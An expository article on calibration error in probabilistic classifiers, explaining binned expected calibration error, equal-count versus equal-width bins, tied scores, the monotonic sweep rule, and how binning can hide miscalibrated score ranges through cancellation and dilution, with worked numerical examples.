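# Calibration error and the choice of bins: what an equal-count expected calibration error can miss

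## What calibration is and what a calibration error measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather service that gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about eighty of them. Meteorologists developed the idea, and it is now also used in medicine and machine learning, where people act on a model's probabilities. The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an analyst sorts the predictions into groups called bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps. The analyst chooses the bins, and the same predictions can have a low ECE with one choice and a high ECE with another.

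### From a rain forecast to a residual

It takes a long run of days to show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If the service gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, since it left a 20% chance of a dry day. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints an early check, a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ranges ten percentage points wide. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts look somewhat low. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. With only 15 days in the first range, though, one more rainy day than expected is not unusual, and every later method has the same difficulty with small groups.

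To state the property exactly, write f(x) for the probability that a model assigns to a yes/no event for a case with input x. This number is the score, z for short. The outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if, for every score z that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = z) = z.

The departure from this ideal at a given score is the residual function:

r(z) = P(Y = 1 | f(X) = z) − z.

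If the event happens in 57% of the cases with score 0.5, then the residual r(0.5) is 0.07. A positive residual means that the scores are too low (underprediction), and a negative one means that they are too high (overprediction). A calibrated model has a residual of zero at every score.

Much of calibration's practical appeal is that it simplifies decisions. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Silva Filho and colleagues show that it is then best to act only when the probability of the event exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and one can apply that threshold directly to calibrated scores. If the ratio changes, one only has to recalculate the threshold. With miscalibrated scores, one has to search for a new threshold on data each time.

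### One number from a curve

The residual function is a curve, and anyone comparing models usually wants a single figure. The exact ECE is the average size of the residual over the population of cases:

exact ECE = E|r(f(X))|.

The squared version averages r(z)² instead, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses the square root of that average as its main definition. This root and the exact ECE are both calculated by raising the absolute residual |r(z)| to a power p, averaging, and taking the p-th root. The exact ECE has p = 1, and the root of the squared version has p = 2. As p grows, the largest residuals get more weight, and in the limit the result is the maximum calibration error, which is the largest |r(z)| at any score.

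The choice between absolute, squared and maximum error matters when errors are uneven. If a model's residual is 0.02 for 95% of cases and 0.30 for the other 5%, its exact ECE is only 0.034, but the root of the squared version is 0.070 and the maximum error is 0.30. None of these is the one correct figure; the choice depends on how much rare, large errors matter. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) recommends squaring, partly because the squared metrics in its experiments agreed better with other metrics on the ranking of ten models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean rank correlation was 0.60 for squared metrics and 0.43 for absolute ones. But on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the absolute metrics did better, with 0.35 against 0.19, so this is not a strong reason to prefer squaring.

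### Why cases have to go into bins

All of these definitions refer to the true frequency of the event at each exact score, and a sample rarely contains that information. If ten cases all have the score 0.7 and the event happens in seven of them, the sample frequency is 0.7 and the measured error is zero. But most models output long decimals. If the ten scores are instead 0.698, 0.699, 0.701 and so on, all different, the sample frequency at each score is either 0 or 1. The apparent residual is then about 0.3 for the seven cases where the event happened and about −0.7 for the other three. The average absolute residual is about 0.42, even though the forecasts are almost the same as before.

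Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give the general form of this problem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. When every score in a finite set of cases is distinct, the ECE of that set equals the mean of |outcome − score|, which is large even for a calibrated model if its scores are far from 0 and 1. Collecting more cases does not help, since each new case has a new score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the same reason for using an approximation, which is that the score is continuous and a finite sample cannot determine the outcome frequency at every value. Avoiding the problem requires an assumption about how the residual behaves between neighbouring scores.

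The usual way out is to treat cases with similar scores as if they had the same score. Divide the n cases into bins, with n_b cases in bin b. Let e_b be the mean score in the bin and o_b the observed frequency of the event there. Then

binned ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |o_b − e_b|, summed over all bins.

Here is the calculation for ten invented rain forecasts, with cuts at one third and two thirds of the scale. An outcome of 1 means it rained.

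| Bin | Scores | Outcomes | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

The binned ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.17. The binned maximum error is the largest gap, 0.30.

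These bins have equal width. Equal-count bins come from sorting the scores and cutting the list into pieces with the same number of cases. On the same forecasts, two equal-count bins of five cases each give gaps of 0 and 0.14, and an ECE of 0.07. With each case in its own bin, the ECE is 0.40. Ten cases are far too few to judge any forecaster, but even with ten thousand, a binned ECE depends on both the predictions and how they are binned.

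Replacing every score with the mean score of its bin gives a coarser predictor with only one score per bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the binned ECE of the original model is the exact ECE of this coarser predictor. Whether the binned ECE also describes the original model depends on how much the residual varies inside the bins.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each of these bins as a point, with the bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor gives points near the diagonal. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is that bin's gap. In the rain example, the points are (0.15, 0.25), (0.45, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.50). The last point is well below the diagonal because the high-probability forecasts of rain were overconfident.

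Some diagrams place the point at the centre of the bin rather than at the mean score, which can be badly misleading. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with four instances scored 0, one of which is positive, and four scored 1, three of which are positive. Both scores are off by 0.25. But with two equal-width bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, so both points fall exactly on the diagonal.

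A plain reliability diagram also leaves out how many cases each bin holds, so readers can't calculate the ECE from it, and a large gap may come from only a few cases. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the scores above each diagram, which supplies the weights.

### Calibrated does not mean informative

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with images, in which a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture has no calibration error on a collection that is half dogs and half cats.

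These constant forecasts are the extreme case of a large family of calibrated forecasts. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that a forecast is calibrated if it equals the true frequency of the event given some summary of the input, however crude. A summary that keeps everything in the input gives the ideal predictor, and one that keeps nothing gives the base rate.

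Conversely, a forecaster can be informative but poorly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster in the same town says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one. The residuals are 0.4 and −0.4, so the exact ECE is 0.4, but anyone who noticed the pattern would know the weather in advance. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, is 0.21 for the constant forecaster and 0.16 for the second (lower is better).

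Silva Filho and colleagues trace how statisticians came to split the Brier score into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The calibration loss is the squared version of the calibration error. The refinement loss remains because cases with different outcomes received the same score. The split is 0 + 0.21 for the constant forecaster and 0.16 + 0 for the second. Relabelling the scores can remove calibration loss, so replacing the second forecaster's 60% with 100% and its 40% with 0% makes its forecasts perfect. Relabelling cannot reduce the constant forecaster's loss. A calibration error therefore needs a measure of accuracy beside it, and a fall in ECE does not prove that a model has become more useful.

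### Models with more than two answers

A model that chooses among many classes outputs a vector of probabilities, which analysts usually reduce to yes/no events in one of two ways. Guo and colleagues use top-answer confidence, which keeps only the highest probability and treats "the top answer was right" as the event. The class-by-class approach treats each class as its own event, such as "it is a cat", and checks each probability separately. Both reductions lose information. If a driving system gives 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "person", its top-answer confidence is the same as if the 0.1 had gone to "animal", although a driver might well act differently. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who use this example, also build a three-class model that passes both checks even though its full probability vectors are wrong. When it outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6),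 but errors at other vectors cancel the difference. From here on, we treat the event as binary, which covers both reductions.

### How the measure came into use

Weather forecasters were the first to have the data to study calibration. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers very large sets of forecasts to check against the weather.

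Medical statisticians also use bins to assess calibration. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, published in 1980, sorts patients by predicted risk, commonly into ten groups of equal size, and compares observed with expected events in each. *Cardiovascular risk algorithms in primary care* gives the calculation. For each group of n patients with K observed and E expected events, the test computes (K − E)² / (E(1 − E/n)), then adds up the ten values and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom. The resulting p-value is the probability of a sum at least this large if the model were calibrated, and does not measure the size of the error. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* points out that a large enough sample will lead to rejection of any model, because all models are wrong, and that the test does not directly show where a model is inaccurate. Clinical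 researchers still use it, sometimes with reservations. In *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, a study of kidney injury in sepsis patients, the p-value was 0.11 in the training group and 0.002 in the validation group. The researchers still judged the model adequately calibrated, citing the test's sensitivity to sample size and the number of groups.

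The ECE used in machine learning comes from Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), *Binary Classifier Calibration*, which defined it together with the maximum calibration error. The paper people usually cite is Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which used both measures to compare ways of correcting a classifier's scores. Guo and colleagues then made the ECE standard. They found that a 110-layer image network was on average much more confident than it was accurate, whereas a small five-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated. That result does not hold for all later models. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which newer networks, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Lane also counts 82 major metrics,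 with about ten new ones a year since the paper by Guo and colleagues.

Naeini and colleagues wrote that they sorted the predictions and partitioned them into ten bins, but they did not state whether the bins had equal width or equal count. Guo and colleagues chose equal width. Nixon and colleagues later listed the omission among the ambiguities of the original definition. The ECE values reported in two papers may therefore measure different quantities.

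## How equal-count bins are made and why they are recommended

Equal-count bins are older than the ECE. In the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, patients were already sorted into groups of equal size, and in 2001 Zadrozny and Elkan used such bins to make a classifier's scores better calibrated. They replaced each case's score with the observed frequency in its bin, a method now known as histogram binning. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, credit it as the first use of bins to correct scores as well as to check them. To measure calibration, an analyst makes the same bins but compares each bin's observed frequency with its mean score.

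### From a sorted list to a number

With n cases and B bins, the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the cases by score, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into B consecutive pieces of n/B cases each. The cuts fall at quantiles of the scores.
3. Find the gap in each piece and average the gaps, weighted by count, as for any binned ECE.

Here are the ten rain forecasts from before, in five bins of two.

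| Scores | Outcomes | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10 | 0, 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 1, 0 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.70, 0.75 | 0, 1 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 0.85, 0.90 | 0, 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Every bin has a weight of 1/5, so the binned ECE equals the unweighted average of the gaps, 0.20. *h-calibration* (2025) points out this equivalence and abbreviates the unweighted average over bins, normally of equal width, as ACE. A reported ACE could also be the "adaptive calibration error" of Nixon and colleagues, which applies equal-count bins to each class separately and then averages over the classes.

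### Leftover cases and tied scores

The number of cases is rarely a multiple of the number of bins. If the ten rain forecasts go into three bins, one bin takes an extra case. The ECE is 0.20 if that is the top bin and 0.15 if it is the bottom bin. In a large sample the effect is small, as long as the leftover cases don't all end up in the same place. Taking 1,009 cases a hundred at a time, from the lowest score up, leaves over the nine highest scores, and dropping them would remove the model's most confident predictions. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, spread the extra cases across the bins by placing the cuts at multiples of (n + 1)/B, rounded to whole positions.

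Tied scores cause much more trouble. Suppose a weather service gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on exactly eighty of them. The ECE should be zero. But the scores are all the same, so a stable sorting routine leaves the rows in their original order. If the file lists the twenty dry days first and we use ten equal-count bins, two bins will contain only dry days and eight will contain only rainy days. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

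Biswas (2026) reports a real case of this error in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*. Biswas recalibrated a detector of fake images with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes and so gives many cases the same score. Where the detector could hardly tell fakes from real images, the steps collapsed into a single score of 0.838. The share of fakes in the evaluation data was 0.830, so the correct ECE was 0.008, but the program returned 0.268 because the rows were in order of their labels. Since this fault appeared mainly where detection was poor, it also produced a correlation of −0.86 between detection ability and calibration error for the main detector. After the fault was fixed, the correlation was 0.01.

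*Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (Pernot, 2023) had described a milder version of this problem for models that predict quantities, where the order of the data added a random component to the result. Ties are also common when language models state their confidence in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports differences of up to 0.037 between equal-width and equal-count ECEs for the same answers.

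Biswas shuffles tied cases by adding a tiny random number to each score before sorting. Gopalan and colleagues instead let a bin exceed the normal size if all its cases have the same score, so if half the cases share a score, they all go into one bin. The second method seems better when many cases are tied and there is little data. In the hundred-day example, it gives an ECE of exactly zero, whereas shuffling gives about 0.09 on average because ten days drawn at random seldom include exactly eight wet ones. However, the second method's bins are no longer equal in count, so their weights matter again.

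### Which data set the cut points

The simplest source for the cut points is the test set itself. Kumar and colleagues used separate data instead. They divided 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 20,000 for recalibrating a network, 5,000 for choosing the bins and 25,000 for measuring the error. When the cut points come from separate data, the bins hold only roughly equal numbers of test cases. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that, for recalibration, the set used to choose the bins can stay small as the rest of the data grows.

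Gupta and Ramdas prove that choosing the cut points from the test set does little harm, even though the same cases are then used to estimate the frequencies. Once the cut points are known, the cases between two neighbouring cuts behave like independent draws from that range of scores, so their outcomes still give a fair estimate of the frequency there. (The exact result leaves out the cases that lie on the cuts and assumes that no scores tie.) Gupta and Ramdas were studying recalibration, where splitting the data can make the new scores less accurate. On records of credit defaults, with 1,000 cases and ten bins, they compared using every case both to place the cuts and to estimate the frequencies with using half for each. The new score was within 0.05 of the observed frequency for about 79% of test cases without the split and 63% with it. The same property of sorted scores applies when measuring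 calibration error.

Comparing models is a better reason to fix the cuts in advance. If the cuts are based on each model's own scores, the third bin might run from 0.40 to 0.60 for one model and from 0.90 to 0.93 for another. The two ECEs are averages over different ranges, so a bin-by-bin comparison means very little.

### Confident models in equal-width bins

The main complaint against equal-width bins is that they fill unevenly, because many models give most answers with a confidence close to 1. Nixon and colleagues note that with the usual ten to twenty bins, one or two then contribute most of the ECE. The other bins hold few cases or none, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) observes.

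Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under that distribution, about 93% of the answers have a confidence above 14/15, which puts them in the top one of fifteen equal-width bins. An answer given with 94% confidence shares that bin with one given with 99.9%. If the same answers are divided into fifteen equal-count bins, fourteen of the bins lie above a confidence of about 0.93, and the fifteenth covers all confidences below that.

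Equal-count bins are narrow where most scores fall and wide where cases are sparse. In this example the lowest bin mixes answers at 0.4 with answers at 0.9, so overprediction and underprediction can offset each other. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that in sparse regions it may be better to compare only cases with similar scores and accept a noisier estimate. Equal-width bins keep 0.4 and 0.9 apart, but only about 670 of 10,000 test images would fall below the top bin, an average of fewer than 50 in each of the other fourteen bins. The observed frequency in a bin of 50 can easily be off by 0.07 by chance.

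Researchers who choose equal counts usually do so to avoid these thin bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models answering four-way multiple-choice questions, gives this reason. It sets the number of bins by Sturges' rule, log₂ n + 1 rounded up, which gives eleven bins for 1,000 answers. Each bin then holds about 90 answers, however the confidences are distributed.

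### Rankings that change less with the number of bins

Nixon and colleagues supplied one of the main empirical arguments for equal counts. They applied eight recalibration methods to one network trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked the methods by calibration error, using many versions of the measure, each with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. To see how much the ranking depended on the number of bins, they used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings were more consistent with equal-count bins, whose mean correlation across bin counts was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins.

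That is a clear advantage, but a correlation of 0.59 still leaves a lot of disagreement about which method is best, and the result comes from a single network. Nixon and colleagues also compared how well different measures agree on the ranking of ten models. The equal-width measures agreed slightly better on all three datasets: 0.58 against 0.51 on CIFAR-10, 0.29 against 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.16 against 0.12 on MNIST. Nixon and colleagues still recommend equal counts because of the first result.

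Stable rankings can also be wrong. If a measure misses a miscalibrated range of scores with both 10 bins and 50, its rankings will be very stable despite that error. The experiment could not show which ranking was correct, because nobody knew the true calibration error of any of these models.

### Simulations with a known error

The true calibration error of a real classifier is unknown, so Roelofs and colleagues simulated data for which they could calculate it. They started from the published outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each classifier they fitted one curve for how common each confidence is and another for the probability that an answer with that confidence is right. Together the curves determine the exact calibration error, which can be calculated by integration (they used the root-mean-square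 version). They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves at each sample size and calculated the binned error of every set, with fifteen bins for the standard measure. The bias is the average binned error minus the exact error.

Equal-count bins had the smaller bias on all three image datasets. The advantage was clearer on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, where confidences are less concentrated near 1. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the advantage to the lower equal-width bins, which hold too few predictions to give good estimates. Chance deviations in those bins tend to inflate the measured error because gaps in either direction count as positive.

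For choosing between the two kinds of bins, this is stronger evidence than the stability of rankings. It depends on the fitted curves, which are only roughly right. The simulated data for the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network had an average binned error of 8.4%, against 6.7% for its real outputs. A bigger limitation is that Roelofs and colleagues considered only accuracy curves that rise smoothly with confidence, so none of the artificial models has a narrow range of scores with a large error of its own. The simulations therefore show that equal-count bins bring the total closer to the truth on average for smooth models, but not whether they would reveal a large error in a narrow range of scores.

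### The sweep rule

The same paper proposes a rule for choosing the number of bins, called the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one bin at a time, dividing the sorted list again at each step. It stops when the observed frequency falls from any bin to the next, and goes back to the previous number of bins. Suppose three bins have frequencies of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and four bins have 0.25, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.95. With four bins, the third frequency is lower than the second, so the sweep settles on three bins.

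The rule is based on the assumption that a reasonable model is right more often when it is more confident. If so, a fall in observed frequency from one bin to the next is a sign that the bins are too small and the frequencies too noisy. Larger samples have less noise, so the number of bins can grow with the data.

Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the sweep could help choose a recalibration method for each of the ten classifiers. The candidates were histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities. The reference choice was the method with the lowest error according to curves fitted to the data. The sweep matched the reference for 7 of the 10 classifiers, while the standard binned ECE matched it for only 3. However, ten classifiers is a small sample, and the fitted curves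 always rise, which the sweep also assumes. Equal counts may not explain the whole improvement, because the sweep also changes the number of bins.

The sweep did less well on perfectly calibrated models. In one simulation of such a model, the best number of bins was four or fewer, but the sweep did not select it. Debiased estimators, which subtract an estimate of the noise, had lower bias in that simulation. The sweep missed real miscalibration less often than equal-width bins did, but both measures needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2% reliably. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably.

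The sweep has a more serious problem when accuracy really does fall over some range as confidence rises. Suppose a model's answers at a confidence of 0.7 are right less often than its answers at 0.6. The sweep stops as soon as the bins are fine enough to show the drop, and it reports the error from coarser bins that don't show it. Roelofs and colleagues accept this because they regard such drops as artifacts of small samples or of differences between datasets. That may be reasonable for the image classifiers they studied, but anyone looking for a faulty range of scores can't assume in advance that there isn't one.

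### Balance beyond the sample

Equal-count bins are exactly balanced only in the data used to set the cuts. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, they are roughly balanced in the whole population too. Suppose n cases are used to set the cuts for B bins. If n is at least c · B · log(B/δ), where c is a fixed constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ every bin holds between 1/(2B) and 2/B of the population. With ten bins, that range is 5% to 20%.

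The proof divides the range of scores into 10B small intervals, each with exactly 1/(10B) of the population. With n that large, the sample share of every small interval is very likely to be within 1/(100B) of its true share. A bin is a run of these intervals plus a fragment at either end, so its share of the sample, P̂, can't be far from its share of the population, P:

0.9 P − 1/(5B) ≤ P̂ ≤ 1.1 P + 1/(5B).

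P̂ is 1/B by construction. Solving for P gives a share between about 0.73/B and 1.33/B, well inside the stated limits. The argument would fail if many scores were tied, because if 20% of the population shares one score, any interval containing that score holds at least 20% of the population.

Equal-width bins have no guaranteed minimum share of the population. One of them might hold only a ten-thousandth of it, too little for even a large test set to give a usable frequency. Kumar and colleagues use the minimum share guaranteed by equal-count bins to work out how many cases are enough to estimate the calibration error of the binned predictor, the coarser model with one score per bin. Equal-width bins can still be analyzed theoretically. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias for both kinds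 of bins.

The lemma controls how many cases a bin holds, but not how wide the bin is or how much the residual varies inside it. In the CIFAR-10 example, the lowest of the fifteen equal-count bins holds a fifteenth of the answers but covers every confidence up to 0.93.

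## How a bin can hide a miscalibrated region

Errors in opposite directions can offset each other when an equal-count bin covers a wide range of scores, as the lowest bin does in the CIFAR-10 example. The invented model below has this problem at the top of the scale, where users are most likely to act on a score.

### An example with 10,000 cases

The model scores 10,000 cases. For 9,000 of them, the scores are spread from 0.10 to 0.60 and are perfectly calibrated. Another 900 cases have a score of 0.65, and the event happens in 69% of them. The last 100 have a score of 0.95, but the event happens in only 59% of them. With ten equal-count bins of 1,000 cases, the calibrated cases fill the lower nine bins and the rest fill the top one.

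| Cases in the top bin | Score | Events implied by the scores | Actual events | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.65 | 585 | 621 | +36 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 59 | −36 |
| All 1,000 | 0.68 (mean) | 680 | 680 | 0 |

All ten bins, including the top one, have a gap of zero, so the binned ECE is 0. (In a real sample of this size, chance alone would raise it to about 0.01.) Yet someone who acts only on scores above 0.9 would expect 95 events in 100 cases and get 59. If the score of 0.95 were correct, the number of events would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2. The shortfall of 36 is more than 16 times that, so a test of these 100 cases alone would almost certainly detect the error.

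Ten equal-width bins put the two groups in separate bins. The 900 cases have a gap of 0.04 and a weight of 0.09, and the 100 cases have a gap of 0.36 and a weight of 0.01. Each group adds 0.0036, so the binned ECE is 0.0072 and the maximum gap is 0.36.

### Cancellation and dilution

Cancellation and dilution both hide the error. Underprediction and overprediction offset each other in the top bin, so the binned ECE is 0 when it should be 0.0072. Even 0.0072 is very low, and few people would look further after seeing it. The overconfident cases are only 1% of the data, which dilutes their error of 0.36 to 0.0036 in the average. Better bins can prevent the cancellation but not the dilution, because the exact ECE of this model is only 0.0072.

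Dilution also happens inside a bin. Suppose the 900 cases at 0.65 were perfectly calibrated, so nothing offset the error at 0.95. The binned ECE would then be 0.0036, which is correct. But the top bin's gap would be 0.036, a tenth of the true error at 0.95, because the bin holds nine calibrated cases for every miscalibrated one. On a reliability diagram, the bin's point would be almost on the diagonal.

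*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) works out what a calibration error can guarantee for decisions based on a threshold. Among the cases that score below a threshold τ, the event rate equals the mean score plus the mean residual. If μ is the share of cases below the threshold, it follows that

event rate below τ ≤ τ + E[|r(Z)| · 1{Z < τ}] / μ,

where 1{Z < τ} is 1 for cases below the threshold and 0 for the rest. The same reasoning applies to cases above a threshold. Since the expectation in the bound can't exceed the exact ECE, the mean error in any region is at most the exact ECE divided by the region's share of cases. For the 100 cases at 0.95, this limit is 0.0072/0.01 = 0.72, which is no help at all. To guarantee a mean error of at most 0.05 in a region with 1% of the cases, the exact ECE would have to be 0.0005 or less.

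### An example where equal-width bins fail

Errors can also cancel within equal-width bins. Suppose a model gives 5,000 cases a score of 0.92 and another 5,000 a score of 0.98. The event happens in 96% of the first group and 94% of the second. With ten equal-width bins, all 10,000 cases fall between 0.9 and 1, where the mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.95, so the binned ECE is 0. With ten equal-count bins, no bin mixes the two groups, so the gap in every bin is 0.04, and the binned ECE equals the exact value of 0.04.

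The equal-width result depends on where the cuts fall. Fifteen equal-width bins have a cut at 0.933, between the two scores, so they also give 0.04. The monotonic sweep misses the error even though it uses equal-count bins. The frequency falls from 96% to 94% with just two bins, so the sweep uses a single bin, where the gap is zero.

So neither kind of bin is safe in general: equal-count bins can fail where scores are sparse, and equal-width bins where they are crowded.

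### Binning never raises the population error

In both examples the binned error was too low, and with the whole population as data it can never be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute value is convex. Let Z be the score of a random case and I_b the range of scores in bin b. The gap in the bin is the size of the average residual there, so

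|E[r(Z) | Z in I_b]| ≤ E[|r(Z)| | Z in I_b].

If we multiply each side by the bin's share of the population and sum over the bins, the left side becomes the binned ECE and the right side becomes the exact ECE. The same proof works for errors raised to any power p ≥ 1, including squared errors.

Binning leaves the absolute calibration error unchanged if the residual never changes sign inside any bin. Even a single bin therefore gives the exact ECE of a network that is overconfident at every score. Cancellation is more of a risk in recalibrated models. Platt scaling, for example, fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve that converts old scores into new ones. When fitted in the usual way, it makes the mean score equal to the event rate on the fitting data. Any residuals that remain there must average to zero, so some are positive and some negative. For squared errors, binning leaves the calibration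 error unchanged only if the residual is constant inside each bin.

By the same argument, cutting each bin into smaller ones either leaves the population error unchanged or raises it towards the exact value. In the 10,000-case example, the error is 0 with ten equal-count bins, 0.004 with 20 and 0.0072 with 100. This pattern is guaranteed only if each new bin lies inside an old one. In the second example, the error falls from 0.04 with two equal-count bins to 0.027 with three, because the middle bin takes half its cases from each group.

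Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the same bound for models that predict a whole distribution for a quantity. The calculation uses the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is calibrated, and the error is their total departure from an even spread. Kipnis considers a model whose departure follows 50 regular waves, with a total error of about 0.127. With ten bins, each bin contains five complete waves, so the highs and lows cancel and the measured error is zero. By Kipnis's formula, the measured error with 303 bins would be about 0.12.

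### How large the hidden error can be

With a single bin, the hidden error can be close to 1. Suppose half the cases score 0.01 and the event always happens, while the other half score 0.99 and it never does. The mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the binned error is 0, but the true error is 0.99. Using more bins does not rule out a large hidden error. In their Example 3.2, Kumar and colleagues show that for any choice of bins there is a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. (The model has to be continuous and able to produce every score between 0 and 1.) The construction has three steps:

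1. Choose the cases so that their scores are spread evenly over a very narrow range around one half, say from 0.49 to 0.51.
2. In each bin, find the mean score p of the cases there.
3. Let the event always happen for the lowest-scoring fraction p of the cases in the bin, and never for the others.

The observed frequency in each bin is then p, the same as the mean score, so every gap is zero. But the true frequency at any single score is either 0 or 1, while the score is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the residual is at least 0.49 in size everywhere. With one bin, for instance, the event always happens at scores below 0.50 and never at scores above it.

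This proves that no set of bins is safe without some assumption about the residual, but real models are unlikely to behave like this. It also isn't clear that such a model should be assigned an error of 0.49. Changing every score to 0.50, a shift of at most 0.01, would make the one-bin version perfectly calibrated. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a general result of this kind by Błasiok and colleagues, in which a predictor can be arbitrarily close to a calibrated one and still have an exact ECE of almost one half. For such predictors, the exact ECE seems more misleading than the binned one. The 10,000-case example is different, because correcting the scores of the 100 overconfident cases means moving each by 0.36.

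The usual assumption is that the residual changes gradually. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, assume that residuals at two scores differ by at most L times the distance between the scores. Binning then changes the error by at most L times the width of the widest bin, which is small when the bins are narrow. In the 10,000-case example, the residual goes from 0.04 at a score of 0.65 to −0.36 at 0.95, so L is at least 1.33. The top equal-count bin is at least 0.30 wide, so the limit is at least 0.40. Equal-count bins have no maximum width, so the limit can be too loose to be useful where cases are sparse.

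### The ImageNet experiment

Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real network, VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated its confidence in its top answer with Platt scaling, then measured the root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 images using different numbers of equal-count bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins, a statistically significant increase. The measured error also increased with finer bins when they used absolute errors or equal-width bins.

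The result fits the theory, since Platt scaling tends to leave residuals of both signs. However, sampling noise also raises the measured error as bins get smaller, and Kumar and colleagues do not mention subtracting it from these figures. In a bin of 250 images with a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.025, which is larger than the original 0.02. Part of the increase could be noise, and "at least twice" is probably too strong as an estimate of the true error. On CIFAR-10, the results for absolute errors, measured on only 8,000 images, were inconclusive.

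### Errors at extreme scores and for rare events

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report calibration separately for extreme predictions or rare events. For models that predict time series, the evidence is mixed on whether extreme predictions are worse calibrated than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared calibration over the whole predicted distribution with calibration at its 10% and 90% points. Models that were overconfident overall were even more overconfident at these two points, while underconfident models were better calibrated there. Error at these points was generally smaller than the overall error, although the scales are not directly comparable.

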